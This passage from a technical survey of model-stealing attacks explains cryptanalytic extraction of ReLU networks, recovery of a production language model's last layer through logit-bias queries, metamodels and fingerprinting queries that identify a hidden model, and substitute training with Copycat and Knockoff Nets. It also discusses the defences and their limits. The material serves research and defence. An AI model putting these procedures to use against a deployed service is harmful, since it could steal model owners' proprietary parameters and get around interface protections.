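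Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of queries, one that grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem rather than exponentially, is enough to find every weight to within any chosen factor. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Retraining a substitute on points near its own boundary produced a near-copy, with a match above 99%, in 827 queries on average.

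Line searches need features that can take any value. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the spammer doesn't need all the weights. If every word change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

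### The last layer of a language model

Large language models are nonlinear, but their last step is linear. The model computes a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, from the input text. It then multiplies the hidden state by a matrix **W** to get one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *h* is the model's width, often a few thousand, while vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens.

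Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2. Two prompts give the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5), and a third gives (5, 0, 5, 10). The third list is twice the second minus the first, and every further list will also be a linear combination of the first two, because the model computes all four logits from only two numbers. An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting many lists of logits and counting how many are linearly independent (the rank of the matrix they form).

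Computers round numbers, which obscures the rank of the stacked matrix. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. With slightly more than *h* lists, the singular values drop sharply after the *h*-th. On six public models, the estimated width was off by at most one, except for GPT-2 Small, where the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions in practice.

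The same calculation gives the matrix **W**, but only multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. This ambiguity is unavoidable because a model could transform its hidden states and undo the transformation in **W** without changing any logit. On the six public models, after the best possible alignment with the true **W**, the recovered matrix had an error 30 to 600 times smaller than that of a randomly initialised matrix.

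Commercial interfaces didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and accepted a "logit bias", a number that customers could add to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker adds 100 to the logits of four unlikely tokens, which puts them in the top five beside the token that was originally most likely. The attacker then subtracts the original top token's log-probability from each of the other four and subtracts the added 100, which gives the difference between each token's logit and the top token's. Repeating the query with four new tokens each time rebuilds the whole list.

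With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that every width was exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
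| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One mitigation Carlini and colleagues suggest is refusing queries that both use logit bias and ask for log-probabilities. An attacker could still increase a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias at that point gives the gap between its logit and the top token's. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, so the restriction makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. All their attacks need some form of logit bias, so removing the option would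 stop them, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as steering the model's output. An owner could also pad the last layer with random extra dimensions. Doing this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the last layer. It isn't a working model, and they see no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the calculation there is no longer linear. A model's width does give a rough idea of its total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret.

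### Where a ReLU network bends

Networks with ReLU neurons are piecewise linear. For example, the network *f*(*x*) = 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1) has one input and one neuron. Its output is 0 up to *x* = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the bend knows that the neuron's bias is −0.5 times its input weight. The change in slope shows that the product of the input and output weights is 6. The attacker can't determine the two weights separately, but can reproduce the output without knowing them.

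The sign is a more serious problem. The function 3 · max(0, 1 − 2*x*) also bends at 0.5, where its slope also increases by 6, from −6 to 0. The two functions differ by 6*x* − 3, a straight line. With a single neuron, the attacker can see which side is flat. In a network with many neurons, the others also contribute straight lines, so one bend alone doesn't reveal the sign.

With several inputs, bends reveal more about the weights. For *f* = 3 · max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1), the gradient is (6, −3) on one side of the bend and (0, 0) on the other. The difference, (6, −3), is proportional to the neuron's weights, (2, −1). If there are other neurons, their contributions are the same on both sides and cancel out. The attacker estimates each gradient from the difference between answers to nearby queries. (An interface that returns exact gradients makes this easier still.)

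### Recovering a network layer by layer

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into an attack on networks with several layers. They treat extraction as codebreaking, in which the parameters are the secret key and the attacker may encrypt any message. They argue that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so it would be surprising if neural networks, which were not designed to withstand them, did so anyway. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that ciphers such as AES and ReLU networks both alternate linear steps with a simple non-linear one. In AES the linear steps are public and only the keys are secret, whereas in a network the linear steps are the secret.

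To find bends, the attacker picks a random line segment through the space of inputs and compares the slope of the output at its two ends. If the slopes differ, there is at least one bend in between, and the attacker can locate one by repeatedly halving the interval. A faster method extends the straight pieces from both ends and computes where they would cross. One more query at that point shows whether there is a single bend there.

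The gradient difference at each bend gives the direction of some neuron's weights, but the attacker doesn't know which layer the neuron is in. A first-layer neuron bends the output along a flat surface that runs through the whole input space, so the attacker finds the same direction at every point on it. A deeper neuron's surface changes direction wherever it meets an earlier neuron's surface. Directions found more than once therefore belong to the first layer, and the attacker sets the rest aside.

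The attacker next finds each neuron's sign. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually compute one input that raises a neuron's value from 0 to 1 without changing the rest of the layer, and another that lowers it to −1. Lowering the value doesn't change the output, since the neuron is already off. If the output changes at the input meant to lower the value, the guessed sign was wrong.

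This check can fail deeper in the network, because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the attacker can't produce every combination of values. It also fails if a layer is wider than the input, which Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say is true of almost all interesting networks. When the check fails, they try every combination of signs for the layer. Testing a combination requires no new queries, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. There are 4.3 billion for a layer of 32 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for a layer of 256.

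Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first layer. But about half the neurons in a layer are off at any given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker combines partial results from several bends. Suppose one bend gives the weights (2, −1, ?, 4) and another gives (?, 3, 6, −12). Both shared entries differ by a factor of −3, so the bends probably belong to one neuron, and the full set of weights is (2, −1, −2, 4). If the factors didn't agree, the bends would belong to different neurons.

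Rounding error also complicates the attack. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. To correct for this, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use the copy to calculate inputs that should lie exactly on a neuron's bend, search the target for the true bend nearby, and solve for the weights again from the corrected points. This cuts the relative error in a layer from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better. The output layer has no ReLU after it, so it can be recovered with ordinary linear equations.

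### Network sizes, queries and errors

The table gives results that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report for their own attack and two earlier ones. "784-32-1" means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one output. The error is the largest difference between the target's and the copy's outputs over all inputs with features between 0 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error |
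|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording | 4.2 million | 0.09 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
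| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Kording | 33.6 million | failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Extracting the 100,480-parameter network, which classified handwritten digits, took less than an hour. The abstract's claim of 100 times fewer queries than earlier work holds only for the deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the newer attack was more precise than Jagielski and colleagues' attack but used two to two and a half times as many queries. The two attacks share the same basic method for one hidden layer, so most of the gain in precision probably comes from better control of rounding error.

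The number of queries per parameter also varies. It is one for a logistic regression, 24 to 30 for the two large, shallow networks, and 92 to 334 for the small, deep ones.

The weak point was the search through all combinations of signs. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues eliminated this search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), using a method that needs a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, and state that it can recover the parameters to any desired precision. Later researchers combined this way of finding signs with the 2020 method of finding weights. They found that recovering the weights up to scale, rather than the signs, now takes most of the running time, according to *Cryptanalytic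 Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

### ReLU networks that return only labels

All these attacks need the network's exact output. An attacker who sees only a label can't measure slopes, but can still follow the decision boundary, which also bends. Suppose a network answers "yes" when *x*₂ is greater than 3 · max(0, 2*x*₁ − 1). A binary search on *x*₂ at several values of *x*₁ finds the boundary points (0, 0), (0.25, 0), (0.75, 1.5) and (1, 3). The boundary is flat until *x*₁ = 0.5, where the neuron switches on, and then rises with a slope of 6. Attackers call such corners dual points. To recover a layer, they find its dual points, group them by neuron and compute the weights from the change in the boundary's direction.

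*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack that in theory gives a functionally equivalent copy of a model from its output labels alone. Extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues then proposed a hard-label attack that they described as running in polynomial time.

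Other researchers have since had trouble with that attack on deeper networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports rerunning it on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 17,000 parameters. The attack didn't recover all the signs in the deep layers. Although it runs in polynomial time, it seems too slow to use on such a network, since one step, sorting the dual points, would have taken more than a month. A new method finished that step in 4.22 hours.

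Several 2026 papers try to close these gaps. *Normal Alignment* presents a statistical method for finding signs in polynomial time and tests it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* carries out the whole attack, from labels to finished copy, on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs and included every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on. The test inputs were random noise, so the figure isn't directly comparable with fidelity on images. The networks were also much smaller than the CIFAR-10 network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked using full outputs.

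### Other kinds of network and the present limit

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input and sees the raw output, and that the network computes with 64-bit numbers. They also assumed that the activation function is piecewise linear, and considered only this assumption fundamental.

Later research supports them in part. Chen, Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), recovered networks with PReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero. Their attack works with the raw output, all the probabilities or only the top few, but they left hard labels and networks much wider than their inputs as open problems. Other work covers functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as ELU, and its results depend on the function and on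 what the interface returns. Language models often use gated layers (GLUs), which multiply the result of one linear step by that of another, but the 2026 work on GLU blocks deals with a single block in isolation. Two more papers, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), drop the requirement that the attacker know the architecture.

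Deep layers remain difficult to recover even when the attack has privileged access to the target. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) tested an attack that used the target's gradients, internal values and parameters. On the largest artificial network, it recovered 51 to 57 neurons of the deepest hidden layer when the network used Leaky ReLU, which scales negative numbers down instead of discarding them. With ordinary ReLU it recovered none, probably because each neuron that is off blocks information from reaching later layers. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the finished copies agreed with their targets only 56.40% and 58.29% of the time.

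Numerical precision is probably the hardest limit to get around. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, but a 16-bit number holds only about three, and many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer. If an attacker measures a slope of 6 with a step of one millionth, the output changes by only 0.000006. Numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart in 16 bits, so the two answers will usually be identical. Against a logistic regression, the attacker could take a larger step, as with the query (100, 200). In a ReLU network, a larger step crosses the bends of other neurons and spoils the measurement. The attack on a language model's last layer avoids the problem because it relies on the rank of a matrix of thousands of answers rather than the difference between two close ones. It worked on public models that use 16-bit numbers.

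*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks rely on high precision, usually 64-bit, and on fairly small or simple ReLU networks whose layers don't get wider. They therefore don't apply to the larger 16-bit image models the paper studies. An attacker who can also take measurements from the hardware isn't bound by these limits.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues give several reasons why language models are harder to extract. The inputs are tokens, so the attacker can't make tiny changes to them. The models contain components that the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which lets the model weigh different parts of a text against each other. They also use non-linear functions other than ReLU, return answers of limited precision and are thousands of times larger than any network that researchers have fully extracted. So far, researchers have recovered all the parameters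 of linear models, decision trees and fairly small ReLU networks, but only one layer of a deployed language model.

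## Inferring architecture and training settings from answers

An attacker may want only a single fact about a model, such as whether it uses ReLU, which algorithm trained it, or which commercial language model a chatbot uses. Side channels can reveal a model's architecture, but the attacks below need only the model's answers.

### Training a classifier on classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) treats inferring a network's design as supervised learning in which each example is a whole network. The attacker trains many networks of known design, sends them all the same inputs and records their answers. A second model, the metamodel, learns to predict a network's design from those answers. The attacker queries the target only at the end, sending it the same inputs and running the metamodel on its answers.

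Oh and colleagues used classifiers of handwritten digits, which took about five minutes each to train. The networks varied in 12 attributes, which allowed 18,144 combinations. They trained a random sample of 10,000 networks, which took the equivalent of 40 days on one graphics processor. They discarded networks with validation accuracy below 98%, then added ensembles, which combine several networks that differ only in their random starting point. They used 5,000 of the resulting 11,282 models to train the metamodel and 1,000 as targets.

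The table gives the metamodel's accuracy, in percent, using 100 queries answered with probability vectors. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | Ordinary images | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
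| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Size of convolution filter | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Convolution layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | eight sizes | 12.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.2 |
| Training algorithm | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
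| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| Which part of the data | seven parts | 14.3 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

Accuracy on individual attributes varied widely around the averages. The metamodel recognised dropout and max pooling almost every time, but it was barely better than guessing at whether the target was an ensemble.

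For the last column, Oh and colleagues adjusted the query images by gradient descent on their own networks, so that the answers would depend as much as possible on the design. They also optimized single images to reveal one attribute each. One such image makes networks with max pooling answer "1" and networks without it answer "0". From the hard label returned for this one query, the attacker can tell with 94.8% accuracy whether the target uses max pooling. The method can distinguish at most ten values of an attribute, because there are only ten digits to answer with, and the images look unnatural enough that a monitor might notice them.

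Ordinary images do much worse with hard labels, where the model returns only the predicted digit. Average accuracy from 100 images was 39.5%, against 34.9% for chance, because good digit classifiers agree on almost every digit. Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label answers reveal a great deal, but with ordinary images this holds only if the label is the least likely digit, which gave 54.4%. An owner who returns only the predicted class therefore hides these attributes fairly well from ordinary queries, but not from optimised ones.

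### Targets outside the collection

A metamodel can only predict attribute values that appeared among the networks it was trained on. If all of those networks had two or three convolution layers, it will predict two or three for a network with four.

Oh and colleagues measured how much such a gap harms the prediction of the *other* attributes, leaving out those the metamodel could not get right. When the models in the collection had two or three layers of each kind and the targets had four, the metamodel kept 77.1% of its usual advantage over chance with ordinary images and 80.7% with optimised ones. When the targets used a training algorithm and a batch size that were both missing from the collection, it kept 64.2% and 70.0%. They consider this not too damaging, but the targets were still digit classifiers with the collection's basic layout, so the test is weak evidence of how the metamodel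 would do on a target with a truly unfamiliar design.

The attacker also needs suitable training data. *DREAM* (2023) points out that the original method trains its collection on the same data as the target, which an attacker usually can't get. Its alternative allows the collection and the target to be trained on data from different domains. In the later version, *DREAM* (2024), a generator network converts the answers into features meant to be independent of the domain, and a separate classifier predicts each attribute from those features.

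Computing time is probably the bigger obstacle. If each network took a day to train instead of five minutes, a collection of 10,000 would take about 27 years on one processor. For ImageNet classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 19 public pre-trained networks from five families and predicted only the family. The metamodel was right 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, where chance would give 20%. Each test network had close relatives in the collection, so the conditions again favoured the attacker.

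Predicting the target's architecture family made adversarial examples only slightly more effective. Examples made against several families fooled the target 82.2% of the time, compared with 85.7% for examples made against the predicted family.

### Recovering the regularisation setting

An attacker can calculate some training settings instead of guessing them. Many algorithms minimise the loss plus a regularisation term, which is a penalty on large weights multiplied by a hyperparameter λ. Finding a good λ usually means training the model many times, so it can take more computation than any other part of the job.

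Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, use the fact that the gradient of the sum of the loss and the penalty is zero at the sum's minimum. The gradients of the loss and the penalty must therefore cancel. Suppose the penalty is λ*w*², a trained weight is 1.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.6. The gradient of the penalty is 2λ*w*, or 3λ, so −0.6 + 3λ = 0 and λ = 0.2.

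Every other weight gives another equation for the same λ. If a second weight is −0.5 and its loss gradient is 0.21, then 0.21 − λ = 0, so λ = 0.21. The two results differ slightly because training usually stops a little short of the minimum. Wang and Gong combine all the equations by least squares, which gives 0.201 here. They prove that the estimate is exact if the weights are at an exact minimum, and that close to the minimum the error grows in proportion to the distance from it. For the regression algorithms they tested, the relative error was below 10⁻⁴.

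The attacker must know the training data, the form of the loss and the penalty, and the trained weights. If the service hides the weights, the attacker can extract them first by solving equations. Few outsiders know this much, but a customer who uploads data to a training service and picks the algorithm from its menu does, and lacks only the service's choice of λ.

Wang and Gong show how such a customer could save money. They trained a logistic regression on Amazon's service, using half of a bank's 45,210 customer records as training data and an outside service, SigOpt, to tune λ. Tuning and training on all the training data cost $1.02. They then tuned and trained on a 3% sample, extracted the weights with 200 queries, calculated λ, and retrained on all the training data with that value. This cost $0.16, and the model's accuracy differed from that of the $1.02 model by 0.92%. Tuning and training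 on only a 15% sample cost about the same, $0.15, but the accuracy differed by 5.1%.

One defence is to round the weights before releasing them. Rounding to one decimal changed the models' test performance by less than 2%, but how well it protected λ, the strength of the regularisation penalty, depended on the type of penalty. With a squared penalty, the estimate in effect divides by the weights, which are often small, so rounding errors grow. With a penalty on absolute values, the penalty's gradient at each non-zero weight is λ or −λ, regardless of the weight's size. The attack on LASSO, a regression method that uses this penalty, still had a relative error of about 10⁻³ or less.

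The attack fails if the algorithm is unknown, since a logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another might have identical weights. It also can't recover batch size, learning rate or dropout, because they don't appear as weighted penalties in the objective. The metamodel of Oh and colleagues predicts batch size and dropout, but only for small digit classifiers.

### Which language model is behind a service

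Many chatbots run on another company's language model without naming it. An attacker who identifies the model can, if it is open, download it and develop attacks on the local copy. A model's owner can use the same identification methods to check whether a service is breaking the model's licence.

Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is unreliable. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that few models could correctly give their own name and almost none could give their exact version. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4, and several others gave the name of an OpenAI product, usually because their developers had trained them on that product's outputs. The operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's message.

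The wrong answers are still useful because different models give different ones. Pasquini and colleagues looked for queries whose answers vary between models but stay stable when the system prompt or the random sampling changes. They chose eight from a pool of about 50, using questions about the model's origin, harmful requests that models refuse in characteristic wording, and mixtures of languages. Like Oh and colleagues, they then trained a classifier on answers from known models, which they ran in simulated applications with 60 system prompts and varying sampling settings. The classifier identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

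Fixed queries can fail if the service filters its input. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ran the eight queries through common filters. One filter flagged three of them as prompt injection, another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety rules, and a filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of 144 query-service pairs. Li and colleagues had a language model write questions to suit the service, so only 3 of their 54 questions were off topic.

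AdaptPrint also uses the target's own answer as evidence. It compares the target with each candidate model in three ways:

- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate continues the target's answer from a point partway through, and AdaptPrint compares the result with what the target actually wrote next. It does this from three different points.
- Both models answer a follow-up question, with the earlier exchange as context.

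Each candidate's score combines similarity of meaning with the number of shared word sequences, and the highest-scoring candidate is selected. The idea is that a long stretch of the target's own text influences the next words more than a hidden system prompt does.

Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts and compared AdaptPrint with three earlier methods, including ZeroPrint and MET. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), estimates how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. MET is a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The table shows how often each method ranked the right model first.

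| Method | 27 candidates, one general reference prompt | 12 candidates, references from many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| MET | 7.5% | 4.2% |

The low score for LLMmap doesn't contradict the 95% that Pasquini and colleagues reported, since the models, prompts and reference data were all different, but it suggests that accuracy on one set of simulated services transfers poorly to another. AdaptPrint's lead depends on how many questions it asks. With just one, it scored between 72.2% and 78.7% in the second setting, about the same as ZeroPrint. Asking three questions takes six queries to the target and costs only about $0.044 in total.

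Here too, the target may be a model outside the collection. AdaptPrint can reject all the candidates if the best one leads the runner-up by too small a margin, but a stricter margin also rejects more correct identifications. A version by Pasquini and colleagues turns a model's answers into a signature and looks for the nearest one in a database, so adding a new model doesn't require retraining. Fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) makes identification harder. AdaptPrint named the original in 8 of 12 runs on two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model. Services that send different queries to different models would further reduce its accuracy.

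### Generation settings and size

A service also chooses how its model picks each next token. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. If two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. An attacker who knows the logits can estimate the temperature by repeating a prompt and counting how often each token appears. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) reports estimates of 0.857, 0.757 and 0.659 for GPT-2 when the true temperatures were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

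Many services also use top-k sampling, which allows only the *k* most likely tokens. If the number of different next tokens a service produces stays the same across many texts, the service is probably using top-k, and that number is the estimate of *k*. Under top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, the number varies with the text.

A customer can test whether a service is using the expected settings, but the test doesn't reveal what the actual settings are. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares outputs generated under various settings with outputs generated at a default temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 1. On two open models, its test detected deviations more reliably than two other statistical tests.

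A language model's total size is harder to establish, although the hidden width that some interfaces revealed is a clue. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters from how much factual knowledge a model has, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) from how well it remembers well-known texts. Larger models can store more, so recall is a plausible measure of size, but it presumably also depends on the training data. The paper on memorised texts acknowledges that an absolute figure may be imprecise or impossible to obtain, and also studies the easier problem of comparing two models' sizes. It doesn't assume that the two come from the same family or had similar training, but differences in training data could mislead the most when the models differ in these ways.

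## Choosing query data: related, unrelated and synthetic inputs

To train a substitute, an attacker needs inputs to send to the target. The query-and-train loop starts from a pool of suitable photographs, but some attackers don't have one, because the owner's kind of data is rare or because they don't know what the target is for. Attacks in the data-driven class differ in where the inputs come from, but the attacker still has black-box access and trains a substitute on the target's answers. Zhao and colleagues call inputs problem-domain data if they come from the same or a similar distribution as the target's training data, and non-problem-domain data if they come from a different one. An attack is data-free if the attacker generates all the inputs.

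All three variants share one objective. The attacker looks for the substitute *M*′ that minimises

E[*L*(*M*′(*x*), *M*(*x*))] + λ*R*(*M*′), with *x* drawn from *D*.

*M* is the target, *L* is a loss that grows as the target's and substitute's answers move apart, and *R* is a penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages overly complicated substitutes. Without the penalty, the objective is the average disagreement on the attacker's inputs. Only *D*, the distribution of those inputs, changes from one setting to another. *D* is close to the inputs that the target's ordinary customers send if the attacker uses problem-domain data, but not if the data is unrelated. In a data-free attack, *D* keeps changing as the attacker trains a generator to produce the inputs.

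The formula measures agreement on *D*, but the attacker wants agreement on the target's real task. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found that the two can differ greatly for substitutes trained on artificial images.

For unrelated data, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the attacker's data distribution and the target's. But an attacker needs a sample of problem-domain data to calculate that distance, which is unavailable in this setting. Knockoff Nets, one of the attacks they cite here, minimises cross-entropy without this penalty.

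### Data from the target's own domain

To collect problem-domain data, the attacker has to know what the target does. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021), in *Copycat CNN*, give the example of a model that recognises dog breeds. An attacker who knows this can gather dog photographs, but labelling them by hand is expensive, so the researchers assume that the attacker's labelled collection would be much smaller than the owner's. Using the target to label the photographs avoids that expense, but the attacker still has to find suitable images, which is easy for dogs and much harder for, say, scans of diseased retinas.

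Data similar to the target's training data gives the attacker a better copy for the same number of queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) copied a classifier of 200 bird species. A substitute trained on the target's answers to the 6,000 images in the target's own training set classified 70.3% of the test images correctly. Another, trained on answers to 60,000 random ImageNet photographs, most of them not of birds, classified 68.0% correctly.

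Comparing the target's own training images with artificial images probably overstates the advantage of real photographs, because few attackers would have those training images. In experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber with 1,000 hard labels, other photographs of the right classes were only a few points better than artificial images.

An attacker with only a few related inputs can generate more from them, as Papernot and colleagues did with 150 images of digits. But according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this approach has succeeded only on small data sets.

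An attack's name doesn't identify the kind of data the attacker had. Zhao and colleagues list Knockoff Nets under both related and unrelated data, and Orekondy and colleagues tested it with both. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets as one of two test attacks. It gives the attacker 20% of the data set that the target's training data comes from, so its Knockoff Nets results were obtained with problem-domain data.

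### Copycat CNN and labels for random photographs

Early distillation researchers assumed that training inputs had to resemble real ones. Correia-Silva and colleagues cite a method by Bucilă and colleagues, who created extra training data by interpolating between neighbouring real examples to keep the new data close to the real distribution.

Correia-Silva and colleagues suspected that an attacker could do without related data. Their reasoning came from research on pictures that mean nothing to a person but that an image classifier assigns to some class with 99% confidence. A classifier evidently gives definite answers far outside its own domain, so perhaps an attacker could also train a copy there. Their attack, Copycat CNN, uses only hard labels:

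1. Collect natural photographs from the internet, whatever they show.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it returns for each.
3. Where some labels are rare, duplicate randomly chosen images with those labels until the classes are balanced.
4. Train the substitute on the photographs and their labels.

A photograph of a bicycle might go into this data set labeled "surprised face". The label correctly records the target's output for that photograph, even though it is wrong as a description.

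The 2018 version of the attack copied classifiers of facial expressions, objects and pedestrian crossings. Each copy reached at least 93.7% of its target's performance when the attackers used only unrelated images, and at least 98.6% when they added images from the problem domain. They also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, and reached at least 97.3% of its performance.

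The 2018 version assumed that the attacker knew the average of the target's training images and subtracted it from each input. Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2021 and also tested copies with a different architecture from the target's. The attack still requires natural photographs, since random noise had already failed in experiments by Papernot and colleagues.

### Why unrelated images carry information

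A classifier returns an output for any image it receives unless its owner builds in a way to reject some. It computes features such as edges, colours, textures and shapes, and turns them into scores for its classes. A bird classifier that receives a photograph of a striped awning might give some probability to a bird with a striped breast. This output reveals something about how the target weighs stripes, which the substitute can use when it later classifies a real bird.

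As with related data, the attacker learns more from each query if the target returns a probability vector instead of a hard label.

Unrelated images are much less useful when most of them get the same label. Suppose a target has ten classes and labels 9,800 of 10,000 unrelated photographs "neutral", with the other 200 spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. Each answer then carries about 0.2 bits of information on average, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten labels were equally common. Duplicating images from the rare classes balances the data and helps when the imbalance is mild, but it adds no new information. In this example, the attacker would still have only about 22 different pictures for each rare class, and the substitute may memorise them.

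Some services also return nothing for irrelevant inputs. A face-analysis service typically checks for a face before describing it, so an attacker who submits a photograph of an awning uses up a query and gets no answer.

### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or the meaning of its classes. For example, the attacker might send a photograph and receive 200 probabilities without knowing that one of them is for a sparrow. Atli and colleagues, who re-examined the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), describe this attacker as weaker than those in earlier work. The attacker does know less, but the attack also benefits from an interface that returns the complete probability vector for every query.

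The four targets were ResNet-34 networks, as were the substitutes in the main experiments. Orekondy and colleagues drew the queries from ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories) or from OpenImages (550,000 photographs from Flickr in 600 categories). The table shows accuracy on the target's test set, in percent. The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the targets' training sets, and the last four columns are for 60,000 queries. "Policy" means a learned policy chose the images.

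| Target's task | Target | Copy from its own training images | ImageNet, random | OpenImages, random | ImageNet, policy | OpenImages, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
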